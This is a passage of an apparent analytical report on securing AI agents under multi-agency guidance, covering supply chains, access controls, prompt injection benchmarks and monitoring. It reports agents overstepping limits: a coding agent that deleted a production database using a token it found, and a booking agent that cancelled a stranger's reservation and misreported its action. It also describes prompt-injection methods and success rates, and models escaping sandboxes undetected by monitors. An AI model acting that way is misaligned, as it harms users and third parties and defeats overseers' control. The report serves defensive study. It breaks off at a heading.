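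The same controls would do less against a subtler request. Suppose an IT employee asks the agent to leave one server unpatched for a week because it is running an important job. Postponing patches is part of the agent's normal work, so its permissions have to allow it, and no logs are deleted. Whether the request is reasonable depends on whether the job exists and how serious the flaw is. The company has to rely on the model's judgement or have a person review the exception. The agent that disables updates to maximise uptime presents the same difficulty, even though no malicious employee is involved. It fits the behaviour category more clearly than the patching agent does.

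### Third-party tools and bills of materials

The patching agent uses the company's own systems, but many agents also depend on tools from outside suppliers. The agencies warn about "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. They also warn about tools that load further packages automatically. They advise organisations to verify outside components, keep a registry of trusted ones, and consult CISA's publications on software bills of materials when buying agents.

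A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, including the components inside those components. The guidance cites a 2025 draft of the minimum contents for these lists. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced that draft in July, with five of the six agencies among the authors. It sets out 17 data fields, including each component's producer, name, version, licence and hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. When researchers disclose a flaw in a widely used component, a company can search its bills of materials for systems that contain it. CISA and its co-authors want the lists to be thorough enough that a company can conclude it is unaffected if the component is not listed.

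A company cannot assume that level of thoroughness. The document does not cover checks for completeness and suggests that recipients use other tools to find unlisted components. It also adds no AI-specific fields, and refers readers to a separate document that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had published in May, less than two weeks after the guidance.

The G7 document adds information about models, training data and security controls. For agents, the most useful additions are the external services a system calls, the tools it uses and the protocols agents use to communicate. The document also calls for a hash of each model's file or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A company that reaches a model through a supplier's online service does not have the weights, so whoever writes the bill of materials should mark the hash as unknown. The company may therefore be unable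 to verify the entry for the model, which is arguably the most important component.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding a field for a system's level of autonomy to the software bill of materials for AI. Its members thought the field could help a company judge how much damage a compromise might do, but they left it out, partly because countries might deal with autonomy differently. A refund agent that needs a clerk's approval for each payment could therefore have the same bill of materials as one that doesn't. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), an announcement from the French cybersecurity agency, says the G7 document will probably change as AI develops, so a later edition might include the field.

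Tools that an agent loads at runtime are a bigger problem. CISA and its co-authors expect a new bill of materials for every version or update, which suits a program that changes only when its producer releases a new build. OWASP's draft entry on agentic supply chains, *ASI04*, points out that agents load tools, prompts and plugins as they run, so part of an agent's logic lies outside the agent and can change.

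Suppose the refund agent uses a currency converter run by another company. The converter's description sits on that company's server, and the model reads it to determine how to use the tool. An attacker breaks into the server and adds an instruction to include the customer's card details in every request. Because the refund agent has no new release, nobody generates a new bill of materials, and the old one still lists the converter correctly.

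The security vendor PointGuard AI states in *OWASP ASI04* that traditional static tools for bills of materials cannot catch this kind of poisoning. The vendor has an interest in saying so, but it is right in this example, because a bill of materials identifies a component without assessing whether the component's text would mislead a model.

More frequent lists would solve part of the problem. Cloud software changes so often that a new list for every change might overwhelm both producers and operators, according to CISA and its co-authors, who suggest automatic snapshots. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that a January 2026 memorandum from the White House budget office lets federal agencies write contracts that entitle them to current bills of materials. For cloud platforms, those contracts should specify that the list covers the software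 actually running. Such a snapshot could show that an agent had loaded an unexpected tool, but not that the description of an expected tool had turned malicious.

The agencies' approved list of tools and versions gives more protection here, because it can stop an agent from using a tool at all. If the company also records a hash of each tool's description, the altered converter would fail the check and stay blocked until someone had reviewed it. The tool's replies would remain a risk because each one is new text from outside, and the agencies recommend validating those too. With a strict list, however, an agent cannot find and use a new tool halfway through a job. This would hardly affect the refund agent, but it could remove much of the reason for having an agent that does open-ended research.

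## Do identity and access controls work for agents?

Identity and access controls would prevent or limit much of the damage in the agencies' scenarios. They are weaker when an agent uses a legitimate permission for an unintended purpose.

### The procurement agent, step by step

In the procurement scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, the company gives its agent broad access to reduce friction and reviews that access only at deployment. Least privilege would have helped most. The company could have let the agent read contracts but not change them, and approve payments only against an existing order.

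Other agents then rely on the procurement agent's outputs. Suppose an accounts agent pays whatever the procurement agent approves. The agencies recommend that agents authenticate each other with mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. This would keep out an impostor, but here the approvals really do come from the procurement agent. The payment system needed to check each approval against independent records, such as the original order and a delivery record. The agencies come close to recommending this when they advise confirming critical parts of an agent's output against several sources.

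Next, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool and inherits the agent's privileges. The agencies do not explain how the attacker does this, but the right control depends on the method. If the tool could read the agent's keys, the attacker took them, and the company should have given the tool its own narrow credential. If the tool only returned text that misled the model (a form of prompt injection), the agent made the requests itself, so the attacker did not need the keys. Separate credentials would not have stopped that, but narrower access would have limited what the agent could misuse.

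The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. Credentials issued for one task would have limited the attack, since the agent could have approved a payment only while a matching purchase was open. For large payments, the agencies would also require a person's approval. That person would need to see the contract and the bank details, because the request alone would look normal coming from a trusted agent.

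The attacker does not appear in the logs because every action is recorded as the procurement agent's. The agencies want logs to record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. Such logs would not have stopped the first payment, but an investigator could have used them to notice that each suspicious approval followed a reply from the same tool.

### Why a permission goes stale

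In the ticket-triage scenario, the system checked the outside scheduling component's access once, at start-up, and stored the approval for reuse. After an attacker took over the component, the agent kept relying on that approval and could use sensitive account-management functions.

The original answer may have been reasonable, but the system gave it before the attack and before the agent's tickets were known. A fresh check could have factored in a security alert about the component, or refused to open an account with no current ticket.

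Developers cache permissions partly to save time, but the saving can be small. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a prototype that checks what agents may do when they pass work to one another. Checking one call against a list of permitted operations typically took about half a millisecond. The prototype still allows some caching. An agent needs fresh permission each time it deletes records or sends data externally, but permission to read personal data lasts until the next scheduled check.

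Zero trust needs least privilege to be useful, because repeating a check does not help if the rule behind it is too broad. If the policy lets the scheduling component manage any account at any time, the system will approve every request. The rule has to depend on something that can change, such as whether the ticket is still open or the supplier has reported a breach.

### An identity for each agent and a decision for each request

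The agencies call an agent with its own identity a "distinct principal", meaning that a system can grant it permissions of its own. The agent signs its requests with a private key, and the receiving system verifies the signatures with the agent's certificate. The agent never has to send the private key, so an eavesdropper cannot copy it from the network.

A registry lists the approved agents and their roles. Systems refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry, and operators regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. This could reveal a test agent that someone forgot to switch off, or one that an attacker added.

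For the refund agent, the process might work like this:

1. A ticket arrives, and the company's identity service issues a credential that covers this customer's charges for 15 minutes.
2. The agent finds a duplicate charge and asks the payment system for a £40 refund, with a fresh cryptographic proof of its identity.
3. The payment system forwards the request to a central policy service, which checks the registry, the agent's role, the ticket and the refund cap.
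4. If the policy service approves, the payment system sends the money. The credential expires when the ticket closes.

An attacker who stole this credential could use it for only one customer, and only for a few minutes. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) call this principle zero standing privilege, meaning that an agent has no access between tasks. They argue that companies built identity and access management mainly for people, while machine identities now outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. At that ratio, staff could hardly issue and revoke each credential by hand, so the process has to be automatic.

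Some of these controls already exist for agents. In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe an open-source platform from their company that creates a certificate for each agent when it starts and deletes the certificate when it stops, by default after five minutes without activity. Agents can reach only the services that a policy explicitly allows. The platform keeps passwords and keys in the isolated compartments that run the tools, so the model never receives them and cannot leak them. The paper reports no tests against attackers and lists hard spending limits as unfinished work.

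A verified identity shows which agent sent a request, but little about why. The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. The refund agent would still pass this test after reading a malicious complaint, because the complaint changes the model's input but not the agent's code. Central services also concentrate risk. Patil acknowledges that an attacker who compromised the prototype's central service would void all its guarantees, and suggests running three copies and requiring two to sign each decision.

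### The PocketOS deletion

A week before the agencies published the guidance, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted production data at PocketOS with no attacker involved. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X in April 2026. This is almost certainly the case that Crowell & Moring described.

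The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is separate from the live system, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. It looked for an API token, which programs use much like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single command that deleted the production database and, as far as Crane could tell, the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup, and its customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars.

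Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete data. According to Crane, every Railway token had practically unlimited power. Railway disputes this. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit a token to one project and environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make this option obvious, and that Crane's token covered the whole account. Even a project token might not have been restrictive enough, because the ones Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act but not which operations it can carry out.

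PocketOS and Railway between them lacked several of the access controls that the agencies recommend:

- **Narrow permissions.** A token for managing domains could delete a database.
- **Short-lived credentials.** The token was long-lived and sat in a file that the agent could read.
- **A separate identity for the agent.** Railway's system handled the request as it would have handled one from an ordinary script.
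- **Separation of environments.** An agent working in staging could reach production.
- **Human approval.** Railway's system deleted the volume immediately, although customers who deleted one through the website had 48 hours to change their minds.

Any one of these controls, properly applied, would probably have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs. None of the controls is specific to AI, so the case supports the agencies' advice to start with established practice. It also shows how much a customer depends on its suppliers. PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent, but it could not add a confirmation step to Railway's system or create a type of token that Railway did not offer.

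Written instructions did not make up for the missing controls. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply, which listed the rules it had broken. The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model produces an explanation after the event the same way it produces any other text. But one rule it quoted prohibited destructive "git commands", which are commands to a program that tracks changes to code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits. A token without permission to delete volumes would have blocked the deletion however the agent read the rule.

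### Permitted actions that serve the wrong purpose

The PocketOS token had too much access, but agents can also do harm with the right amount. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example. A manufacturer's agent reads stock levels, compares quotes and places orders of up to 50,000 rupees. When it reads a supplier's catalogue page that contains instructions, it follows them and places forty bad orders. The agent's identity is valid, its role includes placing orders, and it acts during business hours, so an ordinary access check would have no grounds to refuse any of the orders.

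An access check determines whether an identity may perform an action on a resource, but not whether the action serves the purpose of the person who instructed the agent.

This limitation matters more when an agent combines several actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document and then sends a message outside the company. The agent may have permission for both actions, but together they can leak the document. The refund agent could leak data in the same way by looking up one customer's address and including it in a reply to another.

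Darapaneni and colleagues propose moving the check from data access to the tool call. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each action before it happens. Besides the agent's identity and permissions, it checks where the instruction came from, how much money is at stake, whether the action is reversible, where any data will go and how much of the task's budget remains. It can allow the action, refuse it or send it to a person. An agent may not carry out a consequential action on its own if the instruction came from material it retrieved, so the first bad order would have gone to a human buyer.

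The rule about the source of an instruction is the most ambitious part of the design, and probably the hardest to apply. Darapaneni and colleagues write that the software running the agent can identify where an instruction came from. It can identify the source of each piece of text, but the model combines all the text before proposing an action, so the software may be unable to determine which piece prompted it. The rule is also a problem for the refund agent, because every legitimate refund also starts with a message from outside. The company would have to send every refund to a clerk or treat customers' complaints as trusted instructions. Limits on value, destination and budget are more practical because they apply whatever the reason for the action. The policy passed all twelve of its designers' test cases, but these were sample inputs, not attacks on a working agent.

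Tallam, who works for the software vendor Kamiwaza, argues that existing policy engines, the programs that evaluate access rules, do not extend to agents. These engines evaluate one request at a time, without access to the plan behind it or a record of the agent's earlier actions. They treat the requester as a single identity, and they cannot easily express that a sub-agent has the planner's permissions minus a few. They can only allow or deny a request, when the best response might be to pause the agent or reverse what it has done.

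This criticism is fair for many products but applies less well to the principles behind them. NIST's description of zero trust already allows a decision to depend on recent behaviour, so a company could stay within that framework and still block outside messages after an agent has read a confidential file. Tallam's design keeps an existing policy language for individual requests and adds a layer that tracks the session, which supports extending current access controls more than replacing them. The evidence is still early, because Tallam tested only the core of the policy engine and not the whole system with live agents.

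### Whose authority does a sub-agent use?

Suppose an employee asks a planning agent for a report, and that agent passes part of the work to a sub-agent that can read the payroll. If the payroll system checks only the sub-agent's permissions, the employee may receive salary data he could not have opened on his own. This is called a confused deputy problem, and it arises here because the system doesn't track whose authority the sub-agent is using.

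Tallam's remedy is for authority to shrink at each step. A sub-agent can use only those permissions that everyone in the chain holds:

*effective permissions = user ∩ planner ∩ sub-agent*

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. The employee has no access to the payroll, so the overlap excludes it, whatever the sub-agent could do alone. The same rule would have stopped the malicious employee who asked the patching agent to clean up the firewall logs, if he had no right to delete them himself. The agencies recommend that companies record each grant of authority between agents and give it an expiry time, but they do not say explicitly that a sub-agent must never have more authority than whoever delegated the task.

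Tallam claims that this rule prevents the confused deputy problem by design. The claim is plausible for an agent that works for an employee, but not for one that serves the public. The customer who complains about a duplicate charge has no permission to issue refunds, so if the chain began with her, the refund agent couldn't issue them either. The company therefore has to start the chain with its own authority. The confused deputy problem then remains, because the customer's message influences an agent that can do things she cannot.

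Even when the user is an employee, limiting an agent to that user's permissions only helps if the user lacks the permission an attacker wants. If a finance manager asks an agent to summarise supplier emails, and one of them contains a hidden request for payment, the agent could use the manager's permissions to make the payment. The company could prevent this by giving the agent read-only access for that task, but a person or program would have to work out which permissions each task needs.

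### Mapping delegation to NIST SP 800-53

Patil tested how far NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security and privacy controls, could cover these chains of delegation. Patil picked out 20 controls that apply when one agent delegates to another and matched each to a check in the prototype. The table shows six of them.

| SP 800-53 control | Patil's interpretation for agents | Type of check |
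|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Minimum access for each sub-task | Exact |
| AC-5, separation of duties | At least two agents for high-risk operations | Exact |
| IA-9, service identification | Agents authenticate to each other | Exact |
| IR-4, incident handling | Revoke a faulty delegation and everything that followed from it | Exact |
| AU-6, audit review | Watch for drift from the user's original intent | Probabilistic |
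| SI-4, system monitoring | Watch continuously for the same drift | Probabilistic |

Seventeen of the 20 controls rely on exact checks, which compare lists or verify signatures and so give the same answer every time. The other three (the two in the table and one on insider threats) depend on a small language model that estimates whether a sub-task contradicts the user's original request. The standard version of that model recognised 1.7% of malicious requests. After training on 190 examples of government work, it recognised 88.3%. In a separate test with 23 carefully reworded attacks, however, the intent check missed 20.

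The full system did much better because it also checked which operations an agent called and what type of output the agent produced. It blocked all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark and none of the 366 harmless requests. But Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and acknowledges building each category of attack so that at least one check could catch it. The prototype also stopped 45 attacks that used other techniques, such as altered web addresses. Most of these were attempts to bypass the list of permitted operations, and did not test whether an agent could misuse an operation on the list.

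Patil also rated the prototype against OWASP's ten risks for agents, claiming full coverage of nine and partial coverage of goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. That rating is hard to interpret because several of Patil's names for the risks differ from OWASP's. For example, the fourth entry is "uncontrolled autonomy" in Patil's table but supply-chain vulnerabilities in OWASP's list.

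The partial rating is more informative. The exact checks cannot detect an agent that uses a permitted operation for a malicious purpose, and the intent check is easy to evade. Patil thinks no fixed rule could reliably detect such misuse without restricting the language that agents use. In one of Patil's examples, an instruction to compile data on veterans for partner organisations could be part of a support programme or a plan to sell the data to insurers. The agent would need the same permissions for either.

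## Can prompt injection be managed like other software vulnerabilities?

Access controls cannot stop a harmful action that falls within an agent's permissions, so a company also needs to know how easily an outsider can get the model to attempt one. Security teams already have a routine for handling software vulnerabilities, and prompt injection fits its early steps much better than its later ones.

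Fixing a software vulnerability usually starts when somebody finds the flaw and reports it to the software's maker. The flaw gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone knows they are discussing the same problem. The maker then writes a patch, customers install it, and testers confirm that the attack no longer works.

### Why SQL injection has a fix

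Many programs use the language SQL to query databases. A badly written program pastes whatever a visitor types into a web form straight into a database command, so a visitor who types SQL can read or alter records they should never see. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for that gap. The database then treats the text as data, whatever it contains, which protects the command even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

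Language models have no such separation between instructions and data. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it, regardless of who wrote it. A developer can label an email as untrusted data, but the label is just more text, which the model may ignore.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre once thought prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argued that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Researchers are trying defences such as training models to favour their operators' instructions and marking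 which passages are data. In his view, all such methods impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make.

He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose authority it is using, but they cannot fully repair a language model. The system's owner therefore has to accept some residual risk, even with all the controls in place. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

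His agency co-wrote the guidance five months later, but the guidance does not repeat the warning that prompt injection might be permanent. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe it as a weakness that agents inherit from language models. Some summaries attribute to them the phrase "most persistent and difficult-to-fix threat", which does not appear in the document.

### Trying to patch an email agent

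In the agencies' example, an attacker sends a phishing email to an inbox that an agent monitors, and the email's text causes the agent to download malware. A person might delete such an email unread, but the agent has to read it to do its job.

If the company catches the email and follows the usual routine, it can easily record the attack. EchoLeak, a prompt injection that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action by the user, is recorded as CVE-2025-32711, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

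Patching is harder. The company could block emails that resemble the one it caught, but David C warns against relying on lists of known bad content, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The model's developer could instead train it to resist the attacks that testers have found. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. Closing one route may also leave others open. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, attributed all four to the same flaw.

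Testers then have to confirm the fix. Replaying the original email is a weak test, because an agent can look nearly immune to old attacks and still fail against revised ones. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that use a web browser, tested agents built on seven models across 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded between 0.49% and 4.00% of the time, depending on the model. When the testers revised each attack in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 30.66% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five models.

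### The defences in the guidance

The agencies recommend several defences that act on what the model reads. Developers should validate and sanitise every input, and use filters and semantic analysis, which examines a text's meaning as well as its wording, to detect malicious instructions. They should also give prompts a clear instruction hierarchy with the operator's instructions at the top. Operators should validate the responses that tools return. The agencies say only that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

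The results in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) are consistent with that wording. With no defences, 73.2% of the test attacks succeeded on average. Content filtering reduced this to 41.0%, and adding a layered prompt with explicit boundaries between instructions and data reduced it to 23.4%. The complete set of defences, which a company can add without changing the model, reduced it to 8.7%. But most of the attacks that still worked were among the most sophisticated, which a determined attacker would choose.

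### Success rates in 2026

Published success rates for prompt injection in 2026 range from zero to over 90%, partly because the tests differ. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people competed to attack agents built on 13 models. Competitors could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually cannot. However, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and the attack met criteria for concealment.

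The security firm Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from attacks used in its public competitions, with help from British and American government institutes. In September 2026, Anthropic published Claude Fable 5.1's results on this benchmark and against an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained and tested on the same 40 coding scenarios. Some of Anthropic's tests used "probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, much as the agencies recommend. A stronger setting, auto mode, combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

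*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) tested add-on defences for two web agents against attacks adapted to get past them.

| Test | Target | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 13 models | Over 271,000 in total | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | Fable 5.1 without probes | Up to 15 | 0.1% on the first attempt, 1.0% within 15 |
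| Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker | Fable 5.1 with probes | 200 in each of 40 coding scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, at least one in 36 scenarios |
| Anthropic's browser test | Fable 5.1 in auto mode | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | None |
| Adapted attacks on web agents | The best defence for each of two agents | Not comparable | 74.1% and 69.8% |

A low attack success rate may reflect a weak attack more than a strong agent. All 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, according to results that Anthropic released in February and VentureBeat reported. By September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded against newer Claude models in nearly every coding scenario. Results on Gray Swan's collected attacks also changed between reports. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts against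 Claude Opus 5. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model, after adding 670 attacks and changing how the test handled blocked requests.

The number of attempts matters too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack succeeded against that older model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

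*1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ*

This gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios were much harder to break than others. A company cannot tell from the average whether its agent is one of the hard cases. An attacker can also spread attempts across many targets, as in Anthropic's example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes.

The coding results also show that one safeguard can weaken another. A separate classifier that looks for requests related to cyberattacks diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Without probes, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, all through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, although the classifier may have diverted the hardest ones. Adding probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, so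 attackers needed more tries, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36.

Newer agents seem harder to attack in some settings. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface with safeguards on, attackers' success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt. In a similar test of Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded in only two of 14 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely, so its adaptive tests may overstate the everyday risk.

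The zero in the browser test is also good news, but testers developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not revise them for Fable 5.1. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 would fare against an attacker who keeps adapting.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Since some attacks will probably succeed, David C advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to constrain the agent's actions with safeguards that do not rely on a language model. The email agent, for example, could sort and summarise messages without a tool for downloading files. If it has to open attachments, it could do so in a sandbox with no route to other machines. The agencies' advice on isolation and human approval also aims to limit what they call the "blast radius" of a failure.

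David C also endorses a rule from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's email, the agent could do only what the stranger could do. This would barely limit an agent that sorts email, but it would stop the refund agent from paying anyone, just as Tallam's rule on delegated authority would.

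Some evidence suggests that limits outside the model withstand attacks better than defences within it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a Slack messaging environment and 19% in a banking one. With it, the average across three applications was 4.2%, and an attack adapted to get around it did no better, at 2.6%. In earlier research cited by the paper, adaptive attacks raised success rates against defences inside the model from near zero to over 90%. But the Progent test used a single hand-written adaptive attack on an agent with a relatively weak model, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

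In CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, one model writes a plan from the user's request before the system reads anything untrusted. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails, and conventional software carries out the plan. A malicious email might change a value in the plan, but it cannot add a step. This also prevents the agent from responding flexibly to legitimate requests that arrive by email. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attacks in the benchmark succeeded against a version for several cooperating agents. On a separate benchmark, that version completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than a system that protected each agent individually.

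Limiting an agent's actions helps less when the attacker only wants it to give a false answer. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 7.90% of the time when the goal was to change something in an application, but 40.57% when the goal concerned only the agent's answer. If a phishing email leads the agent to tell an employee that a fake invoice is genuine, there may be no forbidden tool call to block. The company then depends on the employee to spot the fraud, or on a separate check of the invoice before payment.

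Containment is an existing principle that follows from least privilege and from zero trust's assumption that a breach has already happened. The rule about dropping privileges also has a precedent in the computer scientist Kenneth Biba's work from the 1970s, in which a program that reads less trusted data loses the right to alter more trusted data. The unfamiliar part is applying containment to software that an email can make act against its owner without changing the code. This requires access systems to track what an agent has read as well as its identity, and Tallam found that existing policy engines don't record what an agent has read.

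The closest comparison in ordinary security work is probably phishing. Companies do not expect to eliminate the risk that employees will be deceived, so they filter email, train people to recognise tricks, and limit the damage that one deceived employee can do. Prompt injection can go into the same risk register, with a named owner who accepts the residual risk, while the security team still patches the specific attack routes it finds. Agents need more frequent retesting than this comparison suggests, because a supplier can replace the model behind all of a company's agents at once. The company would then need to repeat its tests with attacks adapted to the new model, since the old results might no longer apply.

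## Can monitoring, testing and incident response handle an agent's own behaviour?

An agent can cause harm even when nobody has deceived it. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may game their goals, give false information or behave differently during a test. This is the least conventional part of the guidance, but the agencies still want companies to manage these risks largely with familiar practices. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides AI oversight into auditing before use, monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Security teams already do all of this for other software, but agents make the assumptions behind it less reliable. Anomaly detection requires normal behaviour to be stable, testing before deployment assumes that the system will behave the same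 way in use, and incident response requires a traceable cause.

### The gym booking

In *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, Australia's ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that an AI agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list (Sharma, 2026). A user named Andrew had asked the agent, OpenClaw running Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth in line for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew up to third.

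The booking system did not check whether a user was entitled to cancel a reservation. The agent then told Andrew that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", according to *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026). Andrew told it to reverse the change, but it replied that it could not.

The Australian Signals Directorate responded the next day, linking the incident to the guidance's warnings about goal misalignment and unintended behaviour. It had issued a statement about agents less than three weeks earlier, after OpenAI's models accessed Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, during a test of their hacking ability. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), this time it told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions, especially when those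 actions might affect other people or outside services. It also told companies that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit flaws quickly.

The advice to individuals would not have helped Andrew much in choosing a task, because booking a gym class is already very low-risk. Narrower permissions might not have helped either, since the power to cancel other people's bookings came from the gym's software and not from Andrew. The software lacked an ordinary authorisation check, which the gym's supplier should have had anyway. The agent responded to a question by using this flaw to cancel someone's booking, whereas most people who asked a receptionist the same question would expect only an answer.

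### Monitoring without a stable idea of normal

Anomaly detection compares current activity with a baseline, a record of what a system usually does. For the refund agent, a company could record the number of refunds each day, their average size and the accounts that receive them, and raise an alert when any of these changes sharply. This works as well for an agent as for a conventional script.

The steps an agent takes are harder to compare. The agencies say an agent can respond differently to identical prompts because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text or changes in the environment. Two customers with the same complaint might set off different sequences of tool calls, both legitimate. A narrow baseline would flag many harmless variations, while a wide one would miss harmful ones. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers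 who build agents, and eight raised reproducibility as a risk. One had replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries, and accepted that this came "at a cost of repeatability".

Specification gaming poses a different problem because it may be normal behaviour for the agent. If the refund agent has closed complaints without resolving them since its first day, that behaviour is part of its baseline. The company would have to measure the result it wanted, for instance by counting how many customers complain again within a month.

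Fixed rules need no baseline, and they catch blatant behaviour. A cybersecurity team at IBM flagged one developer's agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the top-level folder that contains everything else on a computer. UK AISI describes a model that faced a test that an accidental misconfiguration had made unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The model did no damage.

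Less noticeable behaviour needs closer monitoring. The agencies want operators to monitor an agent's internal reasoning as well as its inputs and outputs, and to flag any mismatch between its stated intentions and its actions. A common method is to have a second model read the agent's actions, the text it writes while planning, or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties this method depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

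The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. A monitor that reads a model's working therefore has less to check. The site also reported a test in which models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

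An agent's own account is a poor substitute for a monitor. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to AI and human monitors. On average, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it, and none of the most serious ones. Stronger instructions to use the tools made the models call them more often but did not increase reports of serious misbehaviour. Andrew was therefore lucky to get the gym agent's frank message, and a company should not count on getting one. These results support the agencies' recommendation to check agents' reports against system logs.

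### Tests that an agent may recognise

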